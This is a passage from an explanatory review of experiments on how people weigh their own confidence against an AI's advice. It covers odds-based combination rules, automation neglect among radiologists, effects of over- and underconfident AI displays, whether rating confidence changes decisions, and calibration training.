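The rule can also fail when one answer is much more common than the other. Suppose one X-ray in ten shows a certain abnormality. A radiologist gives a 70% chance that it is present, and the AI gives an 80% chance that it is absent. The AI looks more confident, but its 20% chance of an abnormality is twice the usual rate, so its evidence supports the radiologist's answer. Both confidence levels take the rarity of the abnormality into account, so multiplying their odds counts it twice. Dividing the product by the starting odds of 1 to 9 corrects this and gives an 84% chance that the abnormality is present.

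People and AI systems often find the same cases hard, so their errors are rarely independent. The table shows the outcomes for 100 cases if the person is right in 70 and the AI in 90, first with independent errors and then with more shared errors.

| | Independent errors | More shared mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 63 | 68 |
| Only the person right | 7 | 2 |
| Only the AI right | 27 | 22 |
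| Both wrong | 3 | 8 |
| Chance the person is right when they disagree | 21% | 8% |
| Chance they are right when they agree | 95% | 89% |

When the person and the AI disagree, the more accurate of the two is still right more often, and by a wider margin. Their agreement is weaker evidence that the answer is correct, because they may both have made the same mistake.

This assumes that the AI is equally accurate on all 100 cases. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (data-generating process, here the way the AI arrives at its recommendations), Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026) point out that a perfect reasoner would need to know how the AI performs on cases similar to theirs. An AI that is right 80% of the time overall may be right only 60% of the time on the questions people find hardest. Someone who is 65% sure of their answer to such a question should keep it, but would switch if they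 compared their confidence with the AI's overall accuracy.

### Less confident people switch more often

Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, had 27 master's students solve abstract visual puzzles with eight possible answers. The students chose an answer and rated their confidence from 1 to 5, then saw the AI's answer and could change theirs. They then saw an explanation and had another chance to change their answer. The students knew that the AI had been right about 76% of the time.

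The AI contradicted the student's initial answer in 206 cases. In these cases, students adopted the AI's answer 81.8% of the time when their confidence was 1 and 35.9% of the time when it was 5. Each extra point of confidence multiplied the odds of adoption by 0.58 (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.75). If students at one confidence level adopted the AI's answer half the time, those one level higher would adopt it about 37% of the time.

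Cohen and colleagues chose this analysis after collecting the data, and their sample of 27 people is small. The result is in the direction the comparison rule predicts, but ratings from 1 to 5 are not probabilities, so we can't tell whether the students switched at the right point. Cohen and colleagues also say that less switching does not necessarily mean better decisions. Their percentages for what appear to be the same 206 cases imply that the AI was right in 108 of them, or 52%, well below the 76% the students had in mind. Some drop is expected because people are more likely to disagree with an AI when it is wrong, so someone who applies an AI's overall accuracy to every disagreement will tend to trust it too much.

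*How Displaying AI Confidence Affects Reliance and Hybrid Human-AI Performance* (Tejeda Lemus, Kumar and Steyvers, 2023) found the same pattern in a larger experiment. In it, 135 online workers sorted distorted photographs into 16 categories and rated their confidence as low, medium or high, then saw the AI's answer. The more confident they were, the less often they changed their own answer. The paper cites two earlier studies with similar results. Chong and colleagues (2022) tracked people's confidence in the AI and in themselves over time, and found that self-confidence influenced whether people adopted the AI's advice. Tejeda and colleagues (2022) found that reliance depended on the gap between the AI's confidence and the person's own, which is close to the comparison rule.

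### Do people switch at the right point?

Kovach and colleagues collected probabilities before and after the advice, so their results can be checked against the formula. They showed 377 people 160 photographs of faces and asked for the probability that the person pictured was over 21. Participants then saw an AI's judgment, either "More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21", and could revise their probability. The participants' initial probabilities were on the right side of 50% for 61.8% of the photographs, and the AI was right for 76.3%.

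People who started out nearly certain changed their estimates the most when the AI contradicted them. Those who gave "over" at least a 90% chance averaged 97.6% before the AI said "under" and 77.6% afterwards. Most of that movement could not change an answer, since 77.6% still clearly favors "over". People who leaned only slightly against the AI's answer moved about eight percentage points, which was enough to change the answer of someone who had given the AI's answer a 45% chance.

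The formula gives nearly the opposite pattern when it uses the AI's actual error rates and assumes independent errors. A person at 97.6% would drop to only 91%, while someone at 45% who hears "over" would rise to 69%. So people overreacted when they were almost sure and underreacted when they were unsure. One possible reason is that people who state 98% don't mean it literally, and give up some of that certainty as soon as anything contradicts them.

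Kovach and colleagues fitted several rules to these revisions. Under the rule that best predicted the average revisions, people ignore advice that already fits their belief. Otherwise, they move 41% of the way towards a probability that fits the advice. That probability is a 68% chance of "over" when the AI's advice is "over", and a 41% chance of "over" when it is "under". The rule can be used to calculate the confidence at which a typical participant stopped switching, and to compare it with the formula.

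| The person's answer | The AI's answer | Fitted rule: keep own answer above | Formula: keep own answer above |
|---|---|---|---|
| under 21 | over 21 | 63% | 73% |
| over 21 | under 21 | 56% | 80% |

A participant who was 70% sure should have switched in both cases, but the fitted rule predicts that they would have switched in neither. The gap is probably larger than the table suggests, because the formula treats stated confidence as accurate. Participants spread their probabilities over the whole scale, which implies an average confidence of about 75%, but they were right 62% of the time. The fitted rule describes averages, though, and individuals differed a good deal.

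With the AI's advice, participants raised their accuracy from 61.8% to 66.2%, but they would have reached 76.3% by copying the AI every time. Not knowing how accurate the AI was doesn't seem to be the main reason they fell short. Kovach and colleagues told a randomly chosen half of them how accurate the AI was overall, and how often it was right for people over and under 21. This half revised their probabilities in much the same way as the half who weren't told.

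After the experiment, participants also rated how confident they had been in their initial judgments and how accurate they thought the AI was. Participants had given the AI less weight when they reported more confidence in their own judgments, and more weight when they thought it was more accurate. Because the ratings came last, some participants may have inferred their confidence from how often they had stuck to their answers.

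People came much closer to ideal use of the advice in an earlier experiment with distorted photographs, described in *An Empirical Investigation of Reliance on AI-Assistance in a Noisy-Image Classification Task* (Tejeda Lemus, Kumar and Steyvers, 2022). The 132 participants saw the AI's answer and its confidence beside the photograph from the start. Their accuracy was close to what it would have been if they had correctly classified every photograph that either they or the AI could classify correctly alone. They did better with the AI than alone, even when it was worse than people on average.

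The AI was often wrong about the photographs that people were unsure about. A participant who relied on the AI whenever they felt unsure would have relied on it where it was least accurate, but participants did better than that. Tejeda Lemus and colleagues suggest three reasons: people know how well they recognise everyday objects, rating their confidence made them deliberate, and they saw the correct answer after every photograph. Every participant had all three advantages, so the experiment can't show which mattered. Kovach and colleagues' participants also stated their confidence every time but received no feedback during the task, which makes feedback a plausible explanation, though the tasks differed in many other ways.

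These confidence ratings are also harder to interpret than those in the answer-first experiments. Participants gave them with their final answers, while they could see the AI's advice, so a low rating might partly reflect the AI's uncertainty.

### Radiologists and AI predictions

Agarwal and colleagues (2023) studied how radiologists combine their own reading of a chest X-ray with an AI's estimate of the probability of each abnormality. According to Kovach and colleagues' summary, access to the AI did not improve the radiologists' performance on average, for two reasons. The radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight compared with their own judgment, which Agarwal and colleagues call automation neglect. They also treated the AI's prediction as independent of their own reading, although both came from the same image.

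Automation neglect has a precise meaning in the model behind this result, which adds an exponent to each part of the odds formula:

$$\text{odds after advice} = \left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{b}\times\left(\frac{1-q}{q}\right)^{a}$$

A perfect reasoner would have both exponents equal to 1. Automation neglect means that $a$, the exponent on the AI's part, is smaller than $b$, the exponent on the person's own. When Kovach and colleagues fitted a version of this model to their participants, they got 0.51 for the AI and 0.78 for the person. If the AI's confidence is 90%, someone with these exponents keeps their own answer when their confidence is above 81%, although they should do so only above 90%. This is a rough illustration, because the model fitted the face judgments less well than the rule in the table above.

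When the radiologist and the AI agree, the two errors partly offset each other. Treating the AI as an independent second opinion makes agreement seem more reassuring than it is, while giving the AI too little weight makes agreement count for less. When they disagree and the AI is more accurate, both errors make the radiologist more likely to keep an answer they should change. Shared mistakes increase the AI's advantage in disagreements, so a radiologist who assumes independence underestimates that advantage.

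*Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (Martin, 2026) examined whether radiologists with better calibrated confidence gain more from the AI, using data on 227 radiologists from the same research project. Martin converted each probability into a yes or no and counted it as right if it matched the view of a panel of five experts. Accuracy was 90.09% without the AI and 90.61% with it, so there was little gain for calibration to explain.

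Among radiologists who were equally accurate without the AI, those with better calibrated confidence gained more from it. Calibration that was one standard deviation better was associated with an extra gain of 0.49 percentage points (p = 0.026). Martin measured calibration as the gap between a radiologist's average confidence and average accuracy, so overconfidence on some cases could cancel underconfidence on others. When he used expected calibration error with ten bins, which doesn't allow this, the extra gain was 0.36 points and no longer statistically significant. The association is small, and Martin does not claim that improving a radiologist's calibration would produce the gain.

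The neglect that Agarwal and colleagues found may also fade as radiologists get used to an AI. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed nearly 400 radiologists as a hospital system introduced an AI that flags blood clots in the lungs. The radiologists rejected 30% of the flagged clots at first, but only 12% by the second year. They could have learned how good the AI was, become less sure of themselves, or stopped checking as carefully. The rejection rate alone can't distinguish between these explanations, which have very different implications for patients.

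### When the AI's displayed confidence is wrong

The comparison rule works only if the AI's stated confidence is accurate as well as the person's. Researchers can't simply assign people a level of confidence, but several have set the confidence that the AI displays.

Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, randomly assigned 126 people to one of three versions of an AI. Before seeing the AI's suggestion, participants said which of three cities a photograph showed. All three versions were right 70% of the time and differed only in the confidence they displayed.

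| AI's average displayed confidence | Adoption of its advice | Gain in accuracy after advice |
|---|---|---|
| 60% (too low) | 40.5% | 6.5 points |
| 70% (accurate) | 57.0% | 11.9 points |
| 80% (too high) | 69.6% | 7.2 points |

Displayed confidence changed how often people followed the AI, because it was the only difference between the groups. People gained most when the confidence was accurate. Confidence that was too high led them to accept more wrong advice, and confidence that was too low led them to reject more correct advice.

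Only 12 of the 42 participants with the underconfident AI recognised it as underconfident, and 11 of the 42 with the overconfident AI recognised it as overconfident. In a second experiment with another 126 people, Li and colleagues told participants whether the AI was overconfident or underconfident and gave them feedback during practice. About three-quarters recognised the miscalibration this time, but decisions did not improve much. Participants came to trust the AI's answers less in general and rejected right advice along with wrong, when they could have adjusted for its stated confidence, for example by treating 80% as 70%.

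Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026), in *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, report a larger difference. In their study, 184 people answered 20 five-option logic puzzles before and after seeing advice from a simulated AI that was right on half of them. The AI labelled its confidence as high, medium or low. They called the advice calibrated when it was right with high confidence or wrong with low confidence, and miscalibrated when it was right with low confidence or wrong with high confidence. Accuracy rose by 20 percentage points with calibrated advice and by 2 points with miscalibrated advice.

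This is a stricter definition of calibration than the usual one. An AI whose answers at 60% confidence are wrong four times in ten is perfectly calibrated in the usual sense, but many of its individual answers would count as miscalibrated here. Fregosi and colleagues varied something closer to discrimination, which is how well the AI's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones.

The measure of over-reliance is an odds ratio that compares people who gave up a correct initial answer after wrong advice with people who kept it. The measure of under-reliance compares people who kept a wrong answer after correct advice with people who corrected it. Lower values are better on both measures.

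| Advice | Over-reliance (odds ratio) | Under-reliance (odds ratio) |
|---|---|---|
| Calibrated | 0.14 | 0.54 |
| Miscalibrated | 0.46 | 6.29 |
| High confidence | 0.46 | 0.53 |
| Low confidence | 0.14 | 5.96 |

The same values appear twice in the over-reliance column because all the miscalibrated wrong advice had high confidence and all the calibrated wrong advice had low confidence. The under-reliance values nearly repeat for a similar reason. People could have produced this pattern just by following confident advice and ignoring unconfident advice, without knowing whether the confidence was justified. This habit helps when the AI's confident answers are right and hurts when they are wrong.

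Fregosi and colleagues suggest that participants may have partly sensed the mismatch, because they rated calibrated advice as slightly more useful (2.21 against 2.09 on a four-point scale). This is less likely given that Li and colleagues' participants mostly missed a ten-point error. The size of the difference in accuracy is uncertain. Everyone saw the same puzzles in the same order with the same advice, so the puzzles with miscalibrated advice may also have been harder to correct.

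Real AI systems that perform poorly may also give poor confidence estimates. Tejeda Lemus and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned people to see either the AI's top answer alone or all 16 categories shaded by the AI's confidence. The shading raised the odds of a correct final answer by 14% when the AI was better than people, made no clear difference when it was about as good, and lowered the odds by 23% when it was worse. The worst AI was also the worst calibrated, so either its inaccuracy or its poor calibration could explain the lower odds. The shading also showed people the AI's second and third choices, which might have influenced them too.

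Displaying confidence doesn't always have an effect. In *Are You Really Sure?* (2024), Ma and colleagues found that it neither made people's own confidence more accurate nor improved their decisions.

### Does confidence cause the switching?

The experiments on displayed confidence show that changing the confidence an AI displays changes what people do, but none of the studies above shows this for the person's own confidence. Li and colleagues manipulated the AI's confidence, Fregosi and colleagues varied it from puzzle to puzzle, Tejeda Lemus and colleagues (2023) manipulated whether people saw it, and Kovach and colleagues manipulated what people knew about the AI's accuracy. In all the comparisons between confident and unconfident people, the researchers recorded people's confidence without manipulating it.

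Low confidence can predict that people will follow the AI without causing them to, because people also tend to be less confident on hard cases. Suppose students rate their confidence at 2 on hard puzzles, where they have no real solution to defend, and take the AI's answer 80% of the time. On easy puzzles, they can see why their answer works, so they rate their confidence at 4 and take the AI's answer 40% of the time. Confidence would predict switching well, but persuading every student to lower their rating by a point would not change how often they switch, because they would still have a solution to the easy puzzles and none to the hard ones.

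Cohen and colleagues' analysis accounted for whether the initial answer and the AI's answer were right, which removes part of this problem. But a student who worked out a right answer will probably defend it harder than one who guessed it. The analysis also doesn't separate differences between people from changes in one person's confidence. For example, someone who is generally modest may both give low ratings and defer to advice.

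Confidence may still have some effect of its own. In the 2023 photograph experiment, seeing the best AI's confidence made people rely on that AI less when they were highly confident themselves, as you would expect if they were comparing its confidence with their own. A direct test would have to change people's confidence at random while giving everyone the same cases and advice. Ma and colleagues tried to change people's confidence by training them before they worked with the AI.

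## Does stating confidence itself change the decision?

Asking people how sure they are could change how they use advice, even without training. Suppose one loan officer records "approve" and another records "approve, 85% sure", and both then see that the AI recommends rejection. The second officer has had to think about how strong the application is, and may have noticed its weak points. But they have also recorded high confidence, and may be more reluctant to change their decision.

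### The experiment that would isolate the question

To test whether stating confidence changes the decision, researchers would have all participants give an initial answer to the same cases and ask a randomly chosen half to also state their confidence. Everyone would then see the same advice and give a final answer. Because the groups would differ only in the confidence question, any difference too large to be chance would be due to that question. Both groups give initial answers, so researchers could also compare their switch fractions and strict reliance scores.

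People who don't rate their confidence need another task, such as rating something irrelevant. Otherwise they reach the advice a few seconds sooner, and any difference between the groups might come from the extra time the others had to reconsider. It is also safer to keep each person in one group throughout, because the effect of rating may outlast the ratings. Li, Hu and colleagues (2023) report in *Confidence ratings increase response thresholds in decision making* that in Bonder and Gopher's (2019) study, rating confidence in a visual task made people more accurate, and the benefit carried over to a later task without ratings.

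Asking people to rate their confidence could also change their initial answers. Someone who expects to rate their confidence may study the next case more carefully, or worry about it. The two groups would then disagree with the AI on different cases, so their strict reliance scores would describe different sets of decisions. Their final accuracy over all cases could still be compared.

Nobody appears to have published an experiment with AI advice that compares people who are asked to state their confidence with people who aren't. AI studies that record confidence usually record it from everyone, as in the experiments by Cohen and colleagues and by Kovach and colleagues. In *As Confidence Aligns* (2025), participants predicted people's incomes and stated their confidence on every question before they saw the AI's advice. *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative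 AI* (2025) randomly varied whether people received advice, but not whether they rated their confidence. Because every participant in these studies was asked about confidence, the results can't show whether being asked changed their decisions.

### Rating confidence between two answers

The closest match comes from perception research. *Reporting confidence decreases response and change-of-mind accuracy in a perceptual decision task* describes three experiments in which people made a visual judgment and later gave a final answer. Between the two answers, they rated their confidence, did another task or looked at a blank screen. In another condition, they rated their confidence together with the initial answer.

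People who rated their confidence after their initial answer improved less in their final answer than people who looked at a blank screen. They changed their minds less often, and their changes were less likely to correct a mistake. A blank screen leaves people free to go over what they saw, so the rating may have done harm simply by interrupting them, as another task might.

In a conference poster, *Reporting Confidence Reduces the Benefits of Response Revisions*, Siedlecka, Litwin and Paulewicz (2025) describe the same pattern in perceptual and memory tasks. The perceptual results may overlap with the three experiments above, so the memory results are probably the main addition. If the pattern holds for AI advice, stating confidence would make people switch less often and make them worse at choosing when to switch. But these participants were reconsidering their own answers without anyone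 telling them they were wrong.

### Effects on unaided accuracy

Psychologists call it reactivity when measuring someone's performance changes that performance. Petrusic and Baranski (2003) were among the first to test whether confidence ratings have this effect, using perceptual comparisons made by 28 people. People took longer to decide when they had to rate their confidence, but their accuracy did not change significantly. Double and Birney (2019), in *Do confidence ratings prime confidence?*, add that for 80% of the stimuli, errors were more common when people gave ratings, so the experiment may have been too small to detect a real drop in accuracy.

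Later experiments have found both gains and losses. Li, Hu and colleagues had people judge which of two colours filled more of a rectangle, or which of two circles held more dots. After each answer, people either rated their confidence or pressed a number key the computer had picked, so both conditions took similar effort. Double and Birney (2024), in *Confidence judgments interfere with perceptual decision making*, also used a dot-counting task, but sometimes had people give their answer and confidence in one click, choosing among "definitely left", "maybe left", "maybe right" and "definitely right". Everyone in these experiments worked both with and without confidence ratings.

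| Task | People | When they rated confidence | Accuracy with rating | Accuracy without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger coloured area | 28 | after the answer | 82% | 79% |
| More dots, visible until the answer | 28 | after the answer | 87% | 85% |
| More dots, visible for 0.16 seconds | 39 | with the answer | 75% | 78% |
| The same, new participants | 38 | with the answer | 71.3% | 79.2% |
| The same 38 people | 38 | after the answer | 79.8% | 79.2% |

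All the differences except the last are statistically significant. The gains in the first two rows are small in percentage points but fairly consistent across people. Cohen's d, here the average gain divided by how much gains varied from person to person, was about 0.5 in both experiments.

Li, Hu and colleagues attribute the gains to caution. They fitted a model in which people gather evidence until it reaches a threshold and then answer. The ratings raised the threshold but had no detectable effect on how fast people gathered evidence. People also took about 12 to 14% longer to answer. This may explain why ratings after the answer didn't help in Double and Birney's task, where the dots vanished after 0.16 seconds and a more cautious person had nothing left to look at. A loan officer can keep looking at the file, and in that respect is more like the people who gained.

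The losses occurred when people had to decide and judge their confidence at the same time. Many AI studies combine the two in one response, as Kovach and colleagues did by asking for a probability. Participants who answered this way may have given worse initial answers than they would have to a plain yes-or-no question, which would make the AI's advice look more useful. It is unclear whether the losses also occur when people have time to study a case.

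### Confident and unsure people

The average effect can be zero even when rating confidence helps some people and hurts others. *Reactivity to Measures of Metacognition* (Double and Birney, 2019) reviews several experiments with Raven's Progressive Matrices, in which people complete abstract visual patterns, much like the puzzles Cohen and colleagues used. Students who rated their confidence did better than students who didn't. In a sample of older adults, rating confidence improved performance for people who were confident in their reasoning and worsened it for those who weren't, even after the researchers accounted for reasoning ability. Business managers did worse when they rated their confidence, especially on hard puzzles, but that comparison was between two separate studies, and the managers in them may have differed in other ways.

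Double and Birney then tried to find out why confidence matters. They had online workers predict their score, solve 12 puzzles and answer a question after each one. In the first experiment, with 102 people, one group rated how confident they were in their answer. A second group rated how confident they were that two coloured squares matched, a question unrelated to the puzzle. A control group rated how closely the squares matched, so they never saw the word "confident".

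The three groups' average scores did not differ significantly (7.06, 7.18 and 6.88 correct answers). But the effect of rating confidence in the answers depended on the score people had predicted (standardised coefficient 0.35, p = 0.048). Among people who expected to do well, those who rated their confidence did better than the control group. The effect of rating confidence in the squares depended on predicted scores in a similar way (0.36, p = 0.034). Double and Birney conclude that the word "confident" reminds people of how capable they think they are, which changes their performance even if they never reflect on the puzzle.

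The second experiment, with 121 people, compared asking "How confident are you that you answered the previous item correctly?" with asking how *likely* it was that the answer was correct. This time, the "confident" wording hurt the performance of people who had predicted low scores and didn't help those who had predicted high scores. The "likely" wording had no significant effect on either group.

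The evidence is weak for Double and Birney's suggestion that researchers can avoid the problem by rewording the question. When they compared the two wordings directly, the wordings did not differ significantly in how they affected confident and unsure people (p = 0.24). The experiments also differed in who was affected, since confident people did better in the first and unsure people did worse in the second. Double and Birney also excluded 64 of the 287 people they recruited because they got two or fewer puzzles right. If the question pushes some unsure people down to that level, excluding them hides part of the harm.

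Rewording the question may also make the ratings worse at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. In pairs of one right and one wrong answer with different ratings, the right answer had the higher rating about 84% of the time when the question used "confident" and 72% when it used "likely". That is a substantial loss if a designer wants people to use their own confidence to decide when to switch.

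Asking people to rate their confidence doesn't seem to make them better at judging their own performance, either. In another experiment in Double and Birney's review, people who had rated their confidence throughout a reasoning task judged their overall performance less accurately afterwards than people who hadn't. Their final judgments also stayed closer to what they had predicted before they started. Repeatedly rating their confidence may have kept them focused on what they already believed about their ability rather than on how they were doing.

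### Weighing evidence after a choice

People may also treat new evidence differently once they have recorded an answer with high confidence. In *Confirmation Bias through Selective Overweighting of Choice-Consistent Evidence*, Talluri, Urai and colleagues (2018) showed ten people a cloud of moving dots and asked whether it was moving clockwise or anticlockwise of a reference line. They then showed a second cloud, whose direction didn't depend on the first, and asked for the average direction of both. The second cloud influenced the estimate more when it fitted the person's choice than when it contradicted it.

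The person's choice predicted this better than the direction of the earlier cloud did, which suggests that the choice itself mattered. Talluri and colleagues found the same pattern in data from 21 people who did a task with numbers. Each person saw eight numbers, said whether their average was above or below 50, then saw eight more and estimated the average of all sixteen. The researchers measured how much weight people gave to evidence after a choice, not how confident people were, and nobody received advice from an AI.

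People may discount contrary evidence even though they have taken it in. A brain-imaging study, *Confirmation bias through selective readout of information encoded in human parietal cortex*, found that making a choice changed how much later evidence influenced people's judgments, but found no sign that the brain registered that evidence less precisely. If people treat advice the same way, displaying the AI's disagreement more prominently may not be enough to make them use it.

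In *Confidence drives a neural confirmation bias*, Rollwage, Loosen and colleagues (2020) reported three studies with 28, 23 and 25 people. Participants judged which way a cloud of dots was moving, rated their confidence, saw more dots and answered again. The later dots always moved in the correct direction, so anyone who had made a mistake had good reason to change their answer.

The researchers also changed people's confidence without changing their accuracy. They added dots moving the wrong way to some clouds, and enough dots moving the right way to compensate. In the first study, this raised confidence by an average of only 2.4 percentage points, but the effect was much larger for some people than for others. The more a person's confidence rose, the more their changes of mind fell (a correlation of −0.69). This comes closer than the AI studies to showing that confidence itself makes people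 keep an answer, although it still relies on comparing people who reacted differently to the same change.

A confident person should change their mind less often, because they start further from the other answer. Rollwage and colleagues therefore separated the effect of this starting point from a change in how much weight people give new evidence. They found both effects when they modelled people's answers and response times, and the change in weight was larger. In the third study, they tracked the same process in brain recordings. After a confident choice, people's brains responded more strongly to dots that supported it and hardly at all to dots that contradicted it. In the odds formula for combining a person's confidence with the AI's, this would mean that a high $p$ also lowers the exponent $a$ on the AI's part.

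However, everyone in these studies rated their confidence. The studies therefore show how people behave when they are confident, but not whether they would have been just as stubborn if nobody had asked. The studies also didn't use AI advice, and people have more reason to doubt an adviser's competence than to doubt dots they see for themselves.

### Predictions for AI advice

These studies deal with two kinds of confidence. Double and Birney measured how well people expected to do on a whole test, while Rollwage and colleagues measured how sure people were of a single answer. Someone who doubts their ability can still be certain about an easy case.

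The indirect evidence suggests that when people who think highly of their own ability are asked how confident they are, their initial answers will be as good or slightly better, and they will be more likely to keep them when the AI disagrees. This would help when their initial answers were right but hurt when they were wrong. People who doubt their ability may give worse initial answers when asked, especially on hard cases. They would then have more to gain from a good AI, and might end up just as accurate if they readily switched to its answers. A researcher who measured only final accuracy would then miss that their initial answers had got worse. The perception experiments suggest that, on average, people would switch less often if asked, though Li, Hu and colleagues' results suggest that the question could also make people more careful before they answer.

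Studies could easily miss these effects. In the earlier example of 100 cases, suppose the confidence question makes people five percentage points less likely to switch, whether the AI is right or wrong. Strict over-reliance falls from 25% to 20% and strict under-reliance rises from 50% to 55%, but final accuracy falls only from 78% to 77.5%. The switch fraction changes more, from 41% to 36%, but researchers would still need about 1,500 disagreements in each group for an 80% chance of a significant result. If each person saw 20 cases, each group would need around 220 people, and more if people differed in how readily they switch.

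## Training people's confidence before they work with the AI

People who never learn which of their answers were right are unlikely to notice that they are overconfident. Ma and colleagues tried to correct this in the three studies in *Are You Really Sure?* (2024). They first examined how confidence relates to errors without training. They then compared three exercises for making people's confidence more accurate, without any AI. Finally, they tested one of the exercises on people who then worked with an AI.

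In all three studies, participants predicted whether a stranger earns more than $50,000 a year. The main task had 20 cases, chosen so that the AI's displayed confidence would match its accuracy. The AI's confidence averaged 60% in ten cases, of which it got six right, and 90% in the other ten, of which it got nine right. Overall, it was right in 75% of cases.

### Confidence and errors without training

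In the first study, 94 people gave an initial answer, set their confidence on a slider from 50% to 100%, saw the AI's answer and then gave a final answer. Fifty of them also saw the AI's confidence. Ma and colleagues sorted initial answers by what they call confidence-correctness matching:

| Initial answer | High confidence | Low confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Right | matched | mismatched (underconfident) |
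| Wrong | mismatched (overconfident) | matched |

The researchers expected mismatches between confidence and correctness to cause errors when the AI disagreed, because people who are wrong but confident will ignore good advice and people who are right but unsure will give in to bad advice. As expected, among people who saw the AI's confidence, final answers after a disagreement were wrong significantly more often when their initial confidence had not matched their correctness.

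This is weaker evidence than it looks, because much of the higher error rate follows from the definitions. Suppose that when the AI disagrees, people keep 80% of their confident answers and 50% of their unsure ones, whether or not the answers are right. They will end up wrong in 80% of the overconfident cases and 50% of the underconfident ones. In the matched cases, they will be wrong 20% of the time if they were confident and 50% if they were unsure. So the higher error rate mostly repeats the finding that less confident people switch more often. It doesn't show whether changing someone's confidence would prevent the errors.

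Matching is stricter than calibration, as is the standard that Fregosi and colleagues applied to AI advice. The AI in these studies was well calibrated, but it gave six right answers with low confidence and one wrong answer with high confidence, so seven of its 20 answers were mismatches.

Ma and colleagues also found that people with a higher expected calibration error (ECE) had higher under-reliance (a rank correlation of 0.40) and over-reliance (0.34), both by the broad formulas. But differences in skill at the task could produce both correlations. For example, two people might always state 80% confidence and switch to the AI's answer in half of all disagreements, but one is right 75% of the time alone and the other 60%.

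| | More skilled person | Less skilled person |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy alone | 75% | 60% |
| ECE | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| Under-reliance, broad | 12.5% | 20% |
| Over-reliance, broad | 62.5% | 70% |

The less skilled person scores worse on everything, although both people use the advice in the same way. Ma and colleagues warn that the correlations don't establish a cause, so they then changed people's confidence.

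### Three exercises for improving confidence

In the second study, Ma and colleagues randomly assigned 241 people to one of three exercises or a control group. Everyone first predicted ten incomes without learning the answers, and the groups did not differ significantly in accuracy or expected calibration error (ECE) on these predictions. They then completed the 20 cases of the main task, still without AI.

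In the first exercise, people argued against their own answer. After choosing an answer, but before rating their confidence, they had to say which features of the profile might favour the other answer. They also had to name the most likely reason their answer could be wrong. The idea is that people tend to look for evidence that supports what they have already decided, so asking for contrary evidence should make them rate their confidence more carefully.

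In the second exercise, people bet on their answers. They started with 200 coins, worth a dollar in total, and could bet up to ten on each answer before rating their confidence. They won the amount they had bet if the answer was right and lost it if the answer was wrong. They couldn't see their balance during the task because it would have revealed the true answers.

The third exercise, feedback on calibration, was the only one that came before the main task. People worked through 20 extra cases. After each one, they saw the true answer and a label for their confidence: matched to the result, too high or too low. A row of coloured blocks recorded the labels. At the end, they saw their average confidence beside their accuracy. They also saw a chart that divided their answers into five bins by confidence, with an ideal chart for comparison.

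| Exercise | Accuracy, compared with control | ECE, compared with control | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arguing against one's own answer | higher | lower | the most complex and mentally demanding |
| Betting coins | higher | no significant difference | needs a payment scheme |
| Feedback on calibration | higher | lower | takes extra time and needs cases with known answers |

Ma and colleagues suggest that betting failed to improve ECE because losing coins didn't matter enough to people. The stakes were certainly small, since ten coins were worth five cents. But there is also a problem with the bet itself. Someone whose chance of being right is $p$ and who bets $x$ coins can expect to gain

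$$p\,x-(1-p)\,x=(2p-1)\,x$$

This is positive whenever $p$ is above 50%, as it should be for anyone who has picked the more likely of two answers. A person who only wants as many coins as possible should therefore bet all ten every time, whether they are 55% or 95% sure. A cautious person might bet less when unsure, but the game doesn't give anyone a strong reason to work out exactly how sure they are. The scoring rule that Green and Chen used for risk predictions does give people that reason, because they can expect the highest score when they report the probability they believe.

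The feedback exercise can wrongly label well-calibrated answers as underconfident. If 60% counts as low confidence, a perfectly calibrated person who gives ten answers at 60% will be told, on average, that six of them were underconfident. A person who took the labels seriously might raise their confidence when they shouldn't. The chart at the end gives better feedback because it compares confidence with accuracy over many answers.

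ECE can also fall without people getting better at judging how confident to be. If someone always states 80% confidence and their accuracy rises from 65% to 75%, their ECE falls from 0.15 to 0.05. All three exercises raised accuracy, which may explain some of the improvement in ECE. Higher accuracy doesn't always lower ECE, though, since the betting group became more accurate without a significant fall in ECE.

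Ma and colleagues asked participants to rate how appropriate their confidence had been. The control group gave itself higher ratings than did the people who had argued against their own answers or received feedback, even though it had the worst expected calibration error (ECE). People who need this kind of training may therefore not ask for it.

### Working with the AI after training

Ma and colleagues chose feedback training to test with an AI because it had lowered expected calibration error (ECE) without making the task less pleasant. They randomly assigned 57 people to receive the training and 60 to a control group that did only a few demonstration cases. Both groups then answered each case themselves, rated their confidence in that answer, and saw the AI's advice along with its confidence.

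| Outcome | Trained group, compared with control |
|---|---|
| ECE of initial answers | lower |
| Initial accuracy | higher |
| Final accuracy | higher |
| Under-reliance, broad | lower |
| Over-reliance, broad | no significant difference |
| Accuracy after disagreement | no significant difference |
| Switch fraction | no significant difference |
| Following whoever was more confident, after disagreement | more often |

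The trained group's final accuracy was above the AI's 75%, while the control group's was not. But the trained group had already answered 78% of questions correctly before seeing any advice, and its final accuracy was only slightly higher, a difference that was not significant. The result therefore doesn't show that training helped people and the AI achieve more together than either could alone.

Better initial answers can also lower under-reliance without changing how people use advice. Suppose training raises initial accuracy from 70% to 78%, and people switch in 27% of disagreements with or without training, the rate in the real trained group. When the AI is right, the share of wrong final answers falls from 22% to 16%. When the AI is wrong, it falls from 49% to 43%. Under-reliance and over-reliance both appear to improve by six percentage points, though people are no better at judging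 the AI. Accuracy after disagreement depends less on how accurate people are on their own, and it didn't change significantly in the actual study.

The best evidence that training changed how people used advice is that trained people more often went with the more confident judgment, whether their own or the AI's. This is the right approach if both confidence levels are accurate and the errors are independent. It also explains why trained people made fewer errors than the control group when the AI's confidence matched its correctness, but more when the AI was confident and wrong or unsure and right.

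Someone who is right 75% of the time, and whose mistakes are independent of the AI's, will disagree with it on an average of 7.5 of the 20 cases.

| AI's confidence | Disagreements where the AI is right | Disagreements where the person is right |
|---|---|---|
| about 90% | 2.25 | 0.75 |
| about 60% | 1.5 | 3 |

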